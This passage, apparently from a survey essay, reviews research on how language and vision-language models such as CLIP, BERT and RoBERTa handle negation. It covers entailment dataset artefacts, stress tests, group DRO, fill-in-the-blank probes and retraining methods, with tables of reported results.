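To test whether training on more negation would help, Alhamoud and colleagues started with CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned images. They used a language model to suggest objects that could plausibly be in each image but weren't, and an object detector to check that they were absent. They then had the language model write about 30 million negated captions that mentioned the missing objects. They also created 40 million captions for multiple-choice training, with one correct caption and three similar but wrong ones per image. The table shows CLIP's results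 on COCO after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice training | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on negated captions raised the score for negated retrieval by 9.8 points, but fine-tuning on the original captions had already raised it by 6.5, so most of the gain didn't come from negation. The negated captions did reduce the gap between ordinary and negated retrieval from 6.8 points to 0.7.

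The multiple-choice results are clearer. Training on the original captions lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points, while training on the negated captions raised it by 8.1. Adding multiple-choice training brought the total gain to 15.2 points, though retrieval got somewhat worse. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP designed to be more sensitive to word order and sentence structure, gained almost nothing from the original captions and 27.6 points from the full set. Both models still got over 40% of the questions wrong. The gains may also be overstated, because the same language model helped write both the training captions and the test questions.

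These results support an explanation that combines rarity with a shortcut. If rarity were the only cause, more captions of the original kind should have helped a little, but they didn't help on the multiple-choice questions. CLIP improved when training on the new captions penalized ignoring "not", and it improved most when the wrong options differed from the right one mainly in what they negated.

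The variety of the training examples also matters. Earlier researchers trained ConCLIP on negated captions that followed a fixed template. The model learned to distinguish negated captions from ordinary ones, but it gave nearly the same numbers to all negated captions, whatever object they mentioned. Negation still lowered its retrieval score by 18 points on the generated image pairs.

Making the models larger didn't reliably help. Alhamoud and colleagues report that CLIP handled negation no better with 632 million parameters in its image network than with 86 million, although their appendix shows the largest version ahead on two of three datasets. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images and found that performance on negated questions first fell with model size and then rose. Rarity alone doesn't explain the initial fall.

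LLaVA, a chatbot that combines CLIP's image network with a language model trained on ordinary text, did much better than CLIP on the multiple-choice questions. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that this is because its language model was trained on text with far more negation. But LLaVA is also trained differently from CLIP and processes the image and all four options together, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

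### Does negation in text fit the pattern?

Only two of these studies changed the training data. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents, which made a model worse at recalling facts, and Alhamoud and colleagues added negated captions, which made CLIP better at negation. The evidence from arithmetic and ciphers is only correlational. The cipher evidence is more convincing, because rot-2 is no harder to decode than rot-3, while common numbers may be easier to multiply.

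Text models don't show a similar curve for negation cues. The models that Tan and Blanco tested scored at most about five points lower on the rarest cues than on the most common ones. If accuracy depended on cue frequency as strongly as BLOOM's depended on document count, it would fall by about 30 points over a thousandfold difference in frequency, like that between "not" and "forbid".

Perhaps models learn about negation cues as a group, much as they partly transfer facts between names for the same person. That would explain the flat results. If so, examples of "not" should help with "forbid", so the rarity of individual cues can't be the main reason these models get so many questions wrong.

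Frequency can also lead a model to answer from memory instead of from its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted memorised facts, for example by claiming that Poland's capital is London. Models tended to give the memorised answer more often when they were larger or when the entity was more common, though the effect varied considerably between model families.

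The same thing may happen when a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" If so, mistakes with negation should be more common for famous capitals than for obscure ones, the opposite of the pattern for rare facts. A fair test would include only capitals that the model gives correctly when the question has no "not", since the mistake depends on the model being able to produce the capital.

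## Entailment models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction

In an entailment task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or uncertain (neutral) if the premise is true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI, whose premises are image captions. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

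| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Entailment |
| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Neutral |
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Contradiction |

Only the contradiction contains a negation, and the same pattern appears in much of SNLI and MNLI. A model could therefore label many contradictions correctly by detecting a negation cue, without comparing the two sentences. Such a model treats "not" as evidence of contradiction, whatever the word negates. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" makes a different mistake, because it ignores the "not".

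### How the cue came to predict the label

The developers of SNLI and MNLI asked crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used rules of thumb to write quickly, and adding a "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. The workers apparently came up with this themselves, because the sample contradiction in SNLI's instructions has no negation. (Its premise describes two dogs running through a field, and the contradiction is "The pets are sitting on a couch.")

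To find the words that give away a label, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when a word and a label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but two thirds of those containing "never" are. The fraction in the PMI formula is then 2, so the PMI is positive. In the real data, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction.

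A simple classifier that read only the hypotheses got 67.0% of SNLI labels and 53.9% of MNLI labels right. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%. Negation explains only part of this, since none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI occurred in more than 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses. Other clues included length, because neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long.

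Models that read both sentences seem to use the same clues. DIIN, one of the better entailment models of the time, scored 87.6% on the MNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 64.1% on the rest. Some of those may be harder for other reasons, so the 23.5-point gap probably overstates the model's dependence on the clues.

Writers can express contradictions without negation. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian entailment dataset, has hypotheses by lay writers and by experts. The three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were all negations in the lay writers' hypotheses, compared with only one of the top three in the experts' hypotheses.

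Deleting the offending examples doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral hypotheses and start to predict those labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### "And false is not true"

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined 100 mistakes by a leading MNLI model and attributed 13 of them to negation. In one, the premise was that enthusiasm for *The Lion King* on Broadway was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that audiences no longer attended it enthusiastically. The model labelled the pair a contradiction, presumably because of the "no" in the hypothesis.

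For a larger test, they added "and false is not true", the phrase in Arora and colleagues' negation test, to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, which leaves the correct labels unchanged. In another test, they added "and true is true", which works as a control because it lengthens the hypothesis without negating anything. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
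|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Stacked LSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InferSent (LSTM) | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Plain LSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

The negated phrase lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, but the control phrase lowered it by 17, so negation accounts for at most about 6 points of the drop. Some of those may be due to the word "false". A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should also have produced more false contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found more false neutrals. They conclude that the errors came mainly from the extra words, which make the hypothesis less similar to the premise.

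Hossain and colleagues cite a more direct 2019 test by Eric Wallace and others. Adding negation cues to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy to almost zero when the correct label was entailment or neutral. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it found a cue would produce the same result.

### The rarest group in MNLI

The shortcut works well on average because few training examples contradict it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how much this average hides. They pooled MNLI's training and development data, reshuffled it, and divided it into six groups according to the label and whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". ("Not" isn't on the list, so hypotheses whose only negation is "not" count as having none.)

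The smallest group, entailed hypotheses with one of these words, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, so only around 2% of entailed hypotheses contained such a word. A test set with a larger share of this group would introduce a subpopulation shift relative to the fine-tuning data.

Sagawa and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT Base in the ordinary way, by minimising its average loss. The loss is a number that gets larger as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. After 20 passes through the data, BERT classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. On test examples from the same source, it scored 82.5% overall but only 65.7% on its worst group. (The worst group isn't necessarily the smallest.)

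They then tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, and α_g for the group's share of the training data. The two methods minimise different quantities:

ordinary training: α₁L₁(θ) + … + α₆L₆(θ)

group DRO: max(L₁(θ), …, L₆(θ))

The second quantity is an upper bound on the expected loss under any subpopulation shift. If the groups have shares β₁ to β₆ at test time, the expected loss is the average of the group losses weighted by those shares, so it can't be larger than the largest group loss.

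Suppose one group makes up 99% of the data and has a loss of 0.20, while a second makes up 1% and has a loss of 1.50. A change to the model that raised the first loss to 0.25 and lowered the second to 0.50 would raise the average loss from 0.213 to 0.253, making the model worse by the measure ordinary training uses. The same change would lower the largest group loss from 1.50 to 0.50, making the model better by the measure group DRO uses.

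The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. Each example affects the model in proportion to its group's weight.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 passes | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, 3 passes | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 81.4 | 77.7 |

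Group DRO made almost no difference after 20 passes through the training data. By then the model fitted nearly every training example, so no group had much loss left to reduce. After three passes, worst-group accuracy was 11.7 points higher with group DRO than with ordinary training, and overall accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried to correct for rarity more simply, by sampling all six groups equally often. In a separately tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. They suggest that equal sampling gave the rare group too much weight, to the detriment of the others.

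Group DRO made BERT much better on its worst group using the same MNLI examples as ordinary training, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Rarity still matters, because the group is only 0.7% of the examples and mistakes on it barely change the average loss. If the group were larger, ordinary training would penalise the shortcut too.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A developer who sees a model fail a stress test doesn't know whether to change the data or the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find out. They take a model trained on the original dataset, continue training it on a small number of examples from the stress test, and measure its accuracy on new examples from both. They describe three outcomes:

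| Outcome | Likely explanation | Stress tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original data lacked variety | Negation; word overlap ("and true is true") |
| Neither score changes much | The model is weak | Spelling errors; length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict | Numerical reasoning |

The results in the last column are for two older models trained on MNLI: ESIM, which uses LSTMs, and the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order. On the negation test, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set size, were enough to close over 90% of ESIM's performance gap with little loss on the original data. Liu and colleagues conclude that the test exposed an easily filled gap in the training data, not an inability to handle negation.

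But the model may have learned very little about negation. Every hypothesis in the test ends with the same phrase, so a model can recover its accuracy by ignoring that phrase. Naik and colleagues had already seen something similar when they retrained two models on MNLI plus a copy of it with "and false is not true" added. The plain LSTM's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its original score of 70.2% on unaltered pairs, but fell to 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red". The stacked LSTM reached only 49.3% even on the phrase it had trained on.

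Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with the numerical reasoning test. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which are too few to learn arithmetic. Three rules based on whether "more than" or "less than" appears in the premise or the hypothesis can solve about 82% of the test.

They also warn that inoculation is uninformative when most of the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can then raise its score by giving that label more often, whatever the sentences mean.

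### When every hypothesis contains "didn't"

A better test would make the negation cue useless as a clue to the label. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, built one using templates. If the premise is "Dave has only visited Israel", then:

- "Dave didn't visit Israel" is a contradiction.
- "Dave didn't visit Russia" is entailed.
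- "Bill didn't visit Israel" is neutral.

All three hypotheses contain "didn't", so a model has to compare the names of the people and places. These examples come from the negation fragment, the simplest of eight small datasets that Richardson and colleagues call semantic fragments. Five others test logical topics such as conditionals and counting, and also contain some negation. The last two test whether a sentence stays true when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. For example, "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced".

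Each logic fragment has 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the two sets use different names. Richardson and colleagues trained models on ordinary entailment data, then continued training them on the fragments. For each amount of fragment data, they trained several versions with different settings and kept the one with the highest average of its fragment and original scores. This table gives average accuracy on the six logic fragments.

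| Model | Before fragment training | After fragment training | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 47.3 | 98.0 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3 | 86.4 | −5.9 |
| Decomposable attention | 42.1 | 71.7 | −6.7 |

Before BERT was trained on the fragments, it scored slightly lower with both sentences than an LSTM trained on the fragments with the premises hidden, which scored 49.3%. After training on the fragments, BERT scored 98.0% and was only slightly worse on MNLI than before, so BERT Base can learn simple uses of negation.

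These results are better evidence of what each model can learn than of how it will handle ordinary text. The decomposable attention model lost more accuracy on MNLI than BERT did and still didn't master the logic fragments, which Richardson and colleagues partly attribute to its insensitivity to word order. BERT was tested on new names, but in templates it had already seen. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far a model trained on fragments generalises beyond them.

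Inoculation can also fail on less uniform data. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) tested a large RoBERTa model that judged hypotheses against Wikipedia tables. The tests included adding "not" to a false statement to make it true, and changing names, numbers and table rows. Fine-tuning on altered examples didn't fix the problems these tests exposed, and it reduced the model's overall performance. Because the tests changed much more than negation, this result doesn't show that negation was the obstacle.

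### Adding "not" to ordinary sentence pairs

Hossain and colleagues took their sentences from existing datasets instead of templates. In their 2020 study, they randomly selected 500 pairs each from RTE, SNLI and MNLI. An annotator added "not" to the main verb of both the premise and the hypothesis, and a program combined the old and new sentences into three new pairs. This produced 1,500 new pairs per dataset, or 4,500 in total. One set from SNLI looks like this, with the original pair in the first row:

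| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Entailment |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Neutral |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Neutral |

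No simple rule turns the old label into the new ones, so two annotators labelled every new pair independently, and a third person settled disagreements. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for RTE, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MNLI.

Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned three pretrained Transformers (base-size RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet) on the original training data. RoBERTa scored 91.6% on SNLI's ordinary development pairs and 91.7% on those that contained a negation, but only 51.9% on the new pairs. Its score fell from 87.9% to 66.7% on MNLI and from 75.8% to 62.5% on RTE.

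The shortcut from hypothesis negation to contradiction explains only some of these errors. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI was lower when only the premise was negated (46.4%) than when only the hypothesis was (63.6%). The annotation artefact can't directly cause mistakes when the hypothesis has no added "not". A model that ignored the "not" in the premise would make such mistakes, for example by inferring that people who are not working on computers must be near them. SNLI's premises are captions, so few of the premises used in fine-tuning were negated.

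RoBERTa wasn't simply following the shortcut on MNLI either. It scored 63.6% on the pairs in which both sentences were negated. A model that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 14.4%, the share of those pairs that were contradictions.

### Why the MNLI pairs resisted

In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues added 70% of the new pairs to the original training data, fine-tuned the models again, and tested them on the remaining 30%. The first row shows the score from always choosing the most common label across all the new pairs. The other rows show each model's accuracy without and with the new training pairs.

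| Model | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| RoBERTa | 64.4 → 88.2 | 52.0 → 75.3 | 64.0 → 67.3 |
| XLNet | 61.1 → 87.3 | 53.1 → 74.2 | 64.4 → 70.4 |
| BERT | 59.3 → 83.8 | 43.3 → 69.1 | 63.8 → 66.4 |

Accuracy rose by at least 21 points on the RTE and SNLI pairs but by only 2.6 to 6.0 points on the MNLI pairs. With 450 MNLI test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

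Some of the difference comes from the labels. Almost four fifths of the new RTE pairs are labelled "no entailment", and RoBERTa started 14.5 points below the score for always choosing that label. It could have gained those points just by choosing "no entailment" more often, which is the problem Liu and colleagues warned about. The MNLI labels are more balanced, so a model gains much less from learning how common each one is. But RoBERTa ended up above the score for always choosing the most common label, by 9 points on RTE and 19 on SNLI, so it probably learned more than the label frequencies.

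The 1,050 new training pairs were also a tiny fraction of the combined MNLI data, so they might have had little effect in ordinary training. But this can't be the main reason for the small gain, because SNLI is even larger than MNLI and its scores rose by over 20 points.

A more likely reason is that the new pairs filled a bigger gap in SNLI. MNLI already had about 200,000 negated sentences, and the negation was important in roughly half of the negated pairs that Hossain and colleagues read, so another thousand or so examples wouldn't add much. This would also explain why models trained on MNLI did better on their new pairs from the start. Hossain and colleagues point to MNLI's longer and more varied texts, which could make each example less helpful for learning the next. The lower agreement between annotators suggests that some of the MNLI pairs are also harder for people to judge.

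Hossain and colleagues suggest that Transformers may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation from the MNLI pairs. The evidence for such a limit is weak, because they tried only one amount of new data, always mixed with the original training set, and didn't use a method like group DRO to give the rare pairs more weight. BERT Base gained 2.6 points in their experiment, but it mastered Richardson and colleagues' fragments after at most 3,000 examples of each, and in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment it did much better on its worst MNLI group with no new data.

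The better explanation is that models learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction and the fine-tuning data has too few counterexamples to correct this, along with a shortage of negated premises in SNLI. The shortage explains the MNLI results least well, since MNLI has plenty of negation and models trained on it still got about a third of the new pairs wrong. A useful next test would be to train on 10,000 and then 100,000 new MNLI pairs. If accuracy kept rising, that would mean the models had lacked suitable examples. If it levelled off well below the accuracy of human annotators, a limit of the models would become more plausible.

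## Completing negated sentences, and retraining models to do it

Every model in the entailment tests had been fine-tuned, so gaps in the fine-tuning data could explain some of the mistakes. To rule that out, researchers test models that have only been pretrained. They ask the model to fill in a missing word in a sentence, which is the task it learned in pretraining.

### Filling in the blank

A researcher can give BERT "A robin is a ___" and read off the probability it assigns to each word in its vocabulary. Repeating the test with "A robin is not a ___" gives a minimal pair without labelled data or further training.

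In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) built a test of this kind from a 1983 psychology experiment. It has 18 nouns, each with a matching category and a mismatched one, such as "bird" and "tree" for "robin". The true ending is "bird" for "A robin is a ___" and "tree" for "A robin is not a ___". Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all 18 plain sentences and in none of the negated ones. BERT Large's five most probable endings for the negated robin sentence were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

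Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They negated 42,867 sentences from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. For example, "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" became "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". They tested BERT, Transformer-XL and ELMo (an earlier model built from LSTMs). The table shows the percentage of sentences for which each model's top answer was the same with and without the negation.

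| Source of the facts | Sentences | ELMo (larger version) | Transformer-XL | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, each answer fits one subject | 937 | 56.5 | 88.7 | 35.7 | 22.7 |
| T-REx, many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 89.4 | 46.6 | 52.1 | 45.0 |
| T-REx, several answers are correct | 13,096 | 80.5 | 44.2 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 2,996 | 53.5 | 32.0 | 34.9 | 31.3 |
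| SQuAD | 305 | 53.1 | 46.9 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 2,937 | 22.9 | 47.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

BERT Large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and was slightly more confident after "cannot". But it changed its top answer in more than half of all the pairs, so it didn't simply ignore the negation. For example, it completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and the negated version with "Ferrari".

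Kassner and Schütze also compared each model's full ranking of possible answers to a plain question with its ranking for the negated version. The correlation was above 0.85 in most cases. To check whether any two similar questions would correlate this strongly, they compared pairs of plain questions with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. For most kinds of fact, the rankings for these pairs correlated significantly less than those for a question and its negation. Adding "not" therefore usually changed the ranking less than changing the subject did.

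Neither measure counts errors directly. If a model wrongly completes "was born in" with "Rome", repeating "Rome" after "was not born in" produces a true sentence. And changing the answer doesn't prove that the model used the negation properly.

Putting a single irrelevant word on the right topic before a sentence could change BERT's answer more reliably than adding "not". When Kassner and Schütze wrote "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT Large answered "talk". They then took sentences that BERT Large had completed correctly and put before each one a wrong answer that the model already ranked highly. On the largest group of T-REx facts, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 40%.

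### Training on text that is half negated

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in pretraining text. To see what BERT could learn from exposure alone, they trained a BERT Base from scratch on artificial text in which half the sentences were negated.

The text described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a subject was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true. The subjects came in ten groups whose members all had the same properties. For 30% of the subjects, the training text contained only the plain sentences or only the negated ones, and the missing half served as the test set. The model could infer the missing sentences from the opposites or from other members of the group.

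The model completed 90% of its training sentences correctly but only 20% of the new ones. (An appendix gives the second figure as about 50%, described there as no better than guessing.) The rarity of "not" can't explain this result. But the model did equally badly on new plain sentences, so the failure wasn't specific to negation. The training text had a vocabulary of just 349 tokens, and a model trained on nothing else might generalise poorly for many reasons.

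Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned BERT Base to classify the sentences as true or false, and it got 100% of the unseen ones right. BERT Base can therefore learn this simple use of negation from labelled examples. But the fine-tuning both replaced word prediction with true-or-false classification and introduced false sentences, made by adding or removing "not", which the pretraining text had lacked. The experiment doesn't show which change was responsible for the result.

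### Are the test sentences too odd?

People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so a model trained to predict what people write is unlikely to complete "A robin is not a" with "tree". It may be more likely to choose "bird", since "A robin is not a bird of prey" is a sensible thing to write. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank to discourage longer endings like this one. The blank in a negated sentence also has thousands of true completions. A model could encode the fact that robins are birds and still fail a test of whether its completions are true, because it was trained to predict text.

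Ettinger checked this by adding sentences from a 2008 study that had compared natural negations, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", with less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". The table gives the percentage of cases in which BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

| Sentences | BERT Base, plain | BERT Base, negated | BERT Large, plain | BERT Large, negated |
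|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (robin, bird, tree) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Natural | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

BERT did well on the natural negations, so it doesn't always ignore "not". However, each figure for the natural and less natural sentences covers only eight comparisons. Ettinger thinks the natural sentences were easier because similar statements are more frequent in the training data, which would support the rarity explanation, but she didn't count how often such statements appear there.

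Her examples also allow a narrower explanation. After "quitting isn't very" and "a fast food dinner on a first date isn't very", nine of BERT Large's ten top words were favourable, such as "easy", "nice" and "romantic". People write "not very good" much more often than "not very bad". A model that had learned only this pattern would get the sentence about smokers right and the one about vitamins wrong. We can't tell from two examples whether this accounts for all the results.

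Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) answered the objection by supplying context, and found pretrained models more sensitive to negation than the earlier studies had. Their inputs contain all the information needed to determine which word would be wrong. An invented example is "Maria has one pet, a dog. Maria's pet is not a ___." Here "dog" contradicts the first sentence, though it would be correct if the "not" were removed.

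*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) repeated these experiments and found flaws that weaken the conclusions. It then tested the base and large sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on a more controlled version made entirely of minimal pairs. Only RoBERTa Large showed the expected trends, and BERT Base was mostly insensitive to negation. All four models still gave the forbidden word as their top answer in a significant number of cases.

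Context therefore only partly helps the models. The robin sentences are a poor test of how BERT handles negation in ordinary text, and its score of zero on them exaggerates the problem. But BERT Base still failed when the context made the forbidden word obvious, so odd sentences can't be the main reason for its mistakes.

### Why predicting words may not teach negation

In pretraining, the loss for each hidden word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss falls when the model predicts what people write, and adding "not" to a sentence often does little to change which words people write in the blank. Both "The soup was ___" and "The soup was not ___" are likely to continue with a word about temperature or taste.

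Suppose "hot" follows "The soup was" 30% of the time and "The soup was not" 25% of the time (the numbers are invented). A model that ignores "not" will give "hot" a probability of 30% in both cases. If we count only whether the next word is "hot", its average loss on the negated sentences is 0.568, compared with 0.562 for a perfect model. Ignoring "not" raises the loss by only about 1%, although it would reverse the answer to "Was the soup hot?"

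Pretraining text also contains few obvious negative facts that could correct the model, and a blank after "The capital of Cuba is not" seldom has a predictable answer. Kassner and Schütze point out that a model trained this way relies on similar sentences in its training text. If the sentence most similar to a negated one is affirmative, the model repeats the answer from that sentence, which is wrong for the negated one. Ettinger likewise suggests that word prediction may not equip a model to learn what negation implies, because negation often gives little help in predicting the next word.

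On this account, a different objective could do a lot with the same text. Two groups have tried retraining with one.

### Penalising the wrong word

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT Base to avoid a particular word after a negation. They took sentences from Wikipedia and used grammatical rules to negate them. A native speaker judged 94 of 100 sampled negations correct. Each training example joined the original sentence to its negation, with one word hidden:

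"Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___."

The first sentence, called the reference, tells the model what to treat as true. If it is true, "soul" makes the second sentence false, so the training penalises that word with an unlikelihood loss:

L = −log(1 − p(x_u | x))

Here x_u is the word to avoid and x is the whole input. The loss is 2.30 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if it gives it 10%. Ordinary training instead penalises low probabilities.

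A model trained only on this loss might learn to avoid repeating any word from the reference. Hosseini and colleagues therefore added examples in which neither sentence was negated, and trained on these with a distillation loss, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original BERT. They used 20,000 examples for each loss and did not train on LAMA.

They report a mean error rate of 4% on negated LAMA, counting an error when the model's top answer is the word that correctly completes the sentence without the negation. The table gives the error rates in per cent, including those from two control experiments.

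| Training | T-REx | SQuAD | Google-RE | ConceptNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT Base) | 21.4 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Distillation only | 21.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood and distillation, no reference | 21.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| Unlikelihood and distillation, with reference | 11.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

The 4% error rate is less impressive than it seems, because the original rate was only 9%. BERT completes about 17% of the plain sentences correctly, averaged over the four sources, so even a model that ignored every "not" would have an error rate of about 17%. A model can also avoid an error by giving any word other than the one that correctly completes the plain sentence. After training, for example, BERT completed "Charles Nodier did not die in ___" with "vain". The error rate on T-REx, by far the largest source, was still 11.9%.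 But accuracy on the plain sentences changed by less than half a point, so the model hadn't simply lost its knowledge of the facts.

The number of negated sentences is unlikely to explain the improvement. BERT's pretraining text contained an estimated 22 million of them, and this training added 20,000, or about 0.1% as many. The control without a reference also used the unlikelihood loss but did little better than distillation alone. The penalty seems to work only when the input includes a reference that shows why the word is wrong. Without one, a negated Wikipedia sentence may be plausible, and penalising one of its words teaches the model little about "not".

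Hosseini and colleagues didn't train a model on negated sentences with the ordinary objective. Doing so with their own examples would have been counterproductive, because the ordinary loss would reward predicting "soul" in "Humans do not have a rational soul". A fairer control would use 20,000 true negated sentences written by people.

Retraining didn't improve BERT Large at the same learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, its errors fell slightly, but it no longer completed many of the plain facts correctly. On the negated entailment pairs that Hossain and colleagues wrote, the retrained BERT Base gained 9.0 points on RTE, 1.8 on SNLI and 0.3 on MNLI. It scored 74.5% on RTE, still below the 78.9% from always answering "no entailment". Hosseini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the much larger SNLI and MNLI datasets erased what the model had learned about negation.

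### Predicting and reversing polarity

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) blame models' trouble with negation on a lack of training examples in which adding or removing a negation affects whether a passage makes sense. They continued training BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks made from consecutive Wikipedia sentences.

In polarity prediction, the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negation. In polarity reversal, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second is the real continuation or a copy with its negation added or removed. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" can be followed by "It didn't display any images" but not by "It displayed some images". Half the original second sentences contain a negation and half don't, so the model can't tell which continuations are real just by checking for "not".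 The rules that reverse the sentences were correct in 96 of 100 samples.

After this training, Rezaei and Blanco fine-tuned the models on CondaQA, the reading-comprehension benchmark with passages that contain negation. Each question comes with an original passage and three edited versions: one paraphrases the negation, one changes which part of the sentence it applies to, and one removes it. Consistency is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly for all four passages.

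| Model | Accuracy: no extra training | Polarity prediction | Polarity reversal | Consistency: no extra training | Polarity prediction | Polarity reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 45.4 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| BERT Large | 48.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 48.2 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 2.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 64.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 33.5 | 34.0 |

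RoBERTa Base improved most, by 9.1 points in accuracy and 15.2 in consistency. The gains for RoBERTa Large were small compared with the effect of ordinary fine-tuning choices. The CondaQA paper had reported 54.1% for the same model, almost 11 points below Rezaei and Blanco's starting score. Even the best model in the table answered only about a third of the questions consistently.

Both tasks also reduced errors on negated LAMA. Polarity reversal cut BERT Base's error rate on T-REx from 22.3% to 2.4%, a lower rate than Hosseini and colleagues achieved. Rezaei and Blanco warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a model that gave random answers whenever it found a negation would do just as well.

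On the negated RTE pairs, polarity reversal raised BERT Large's score from 53.4% to 78.9%, exactly what a model would get by always answering "no entailment". BERT Large may have learned more than that, but we can't tell from the overall score. On the negated MNLI pairs, its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and RoBERTa Large's didn't change. Extra fine-tuning data had also done little to help on these pairs.

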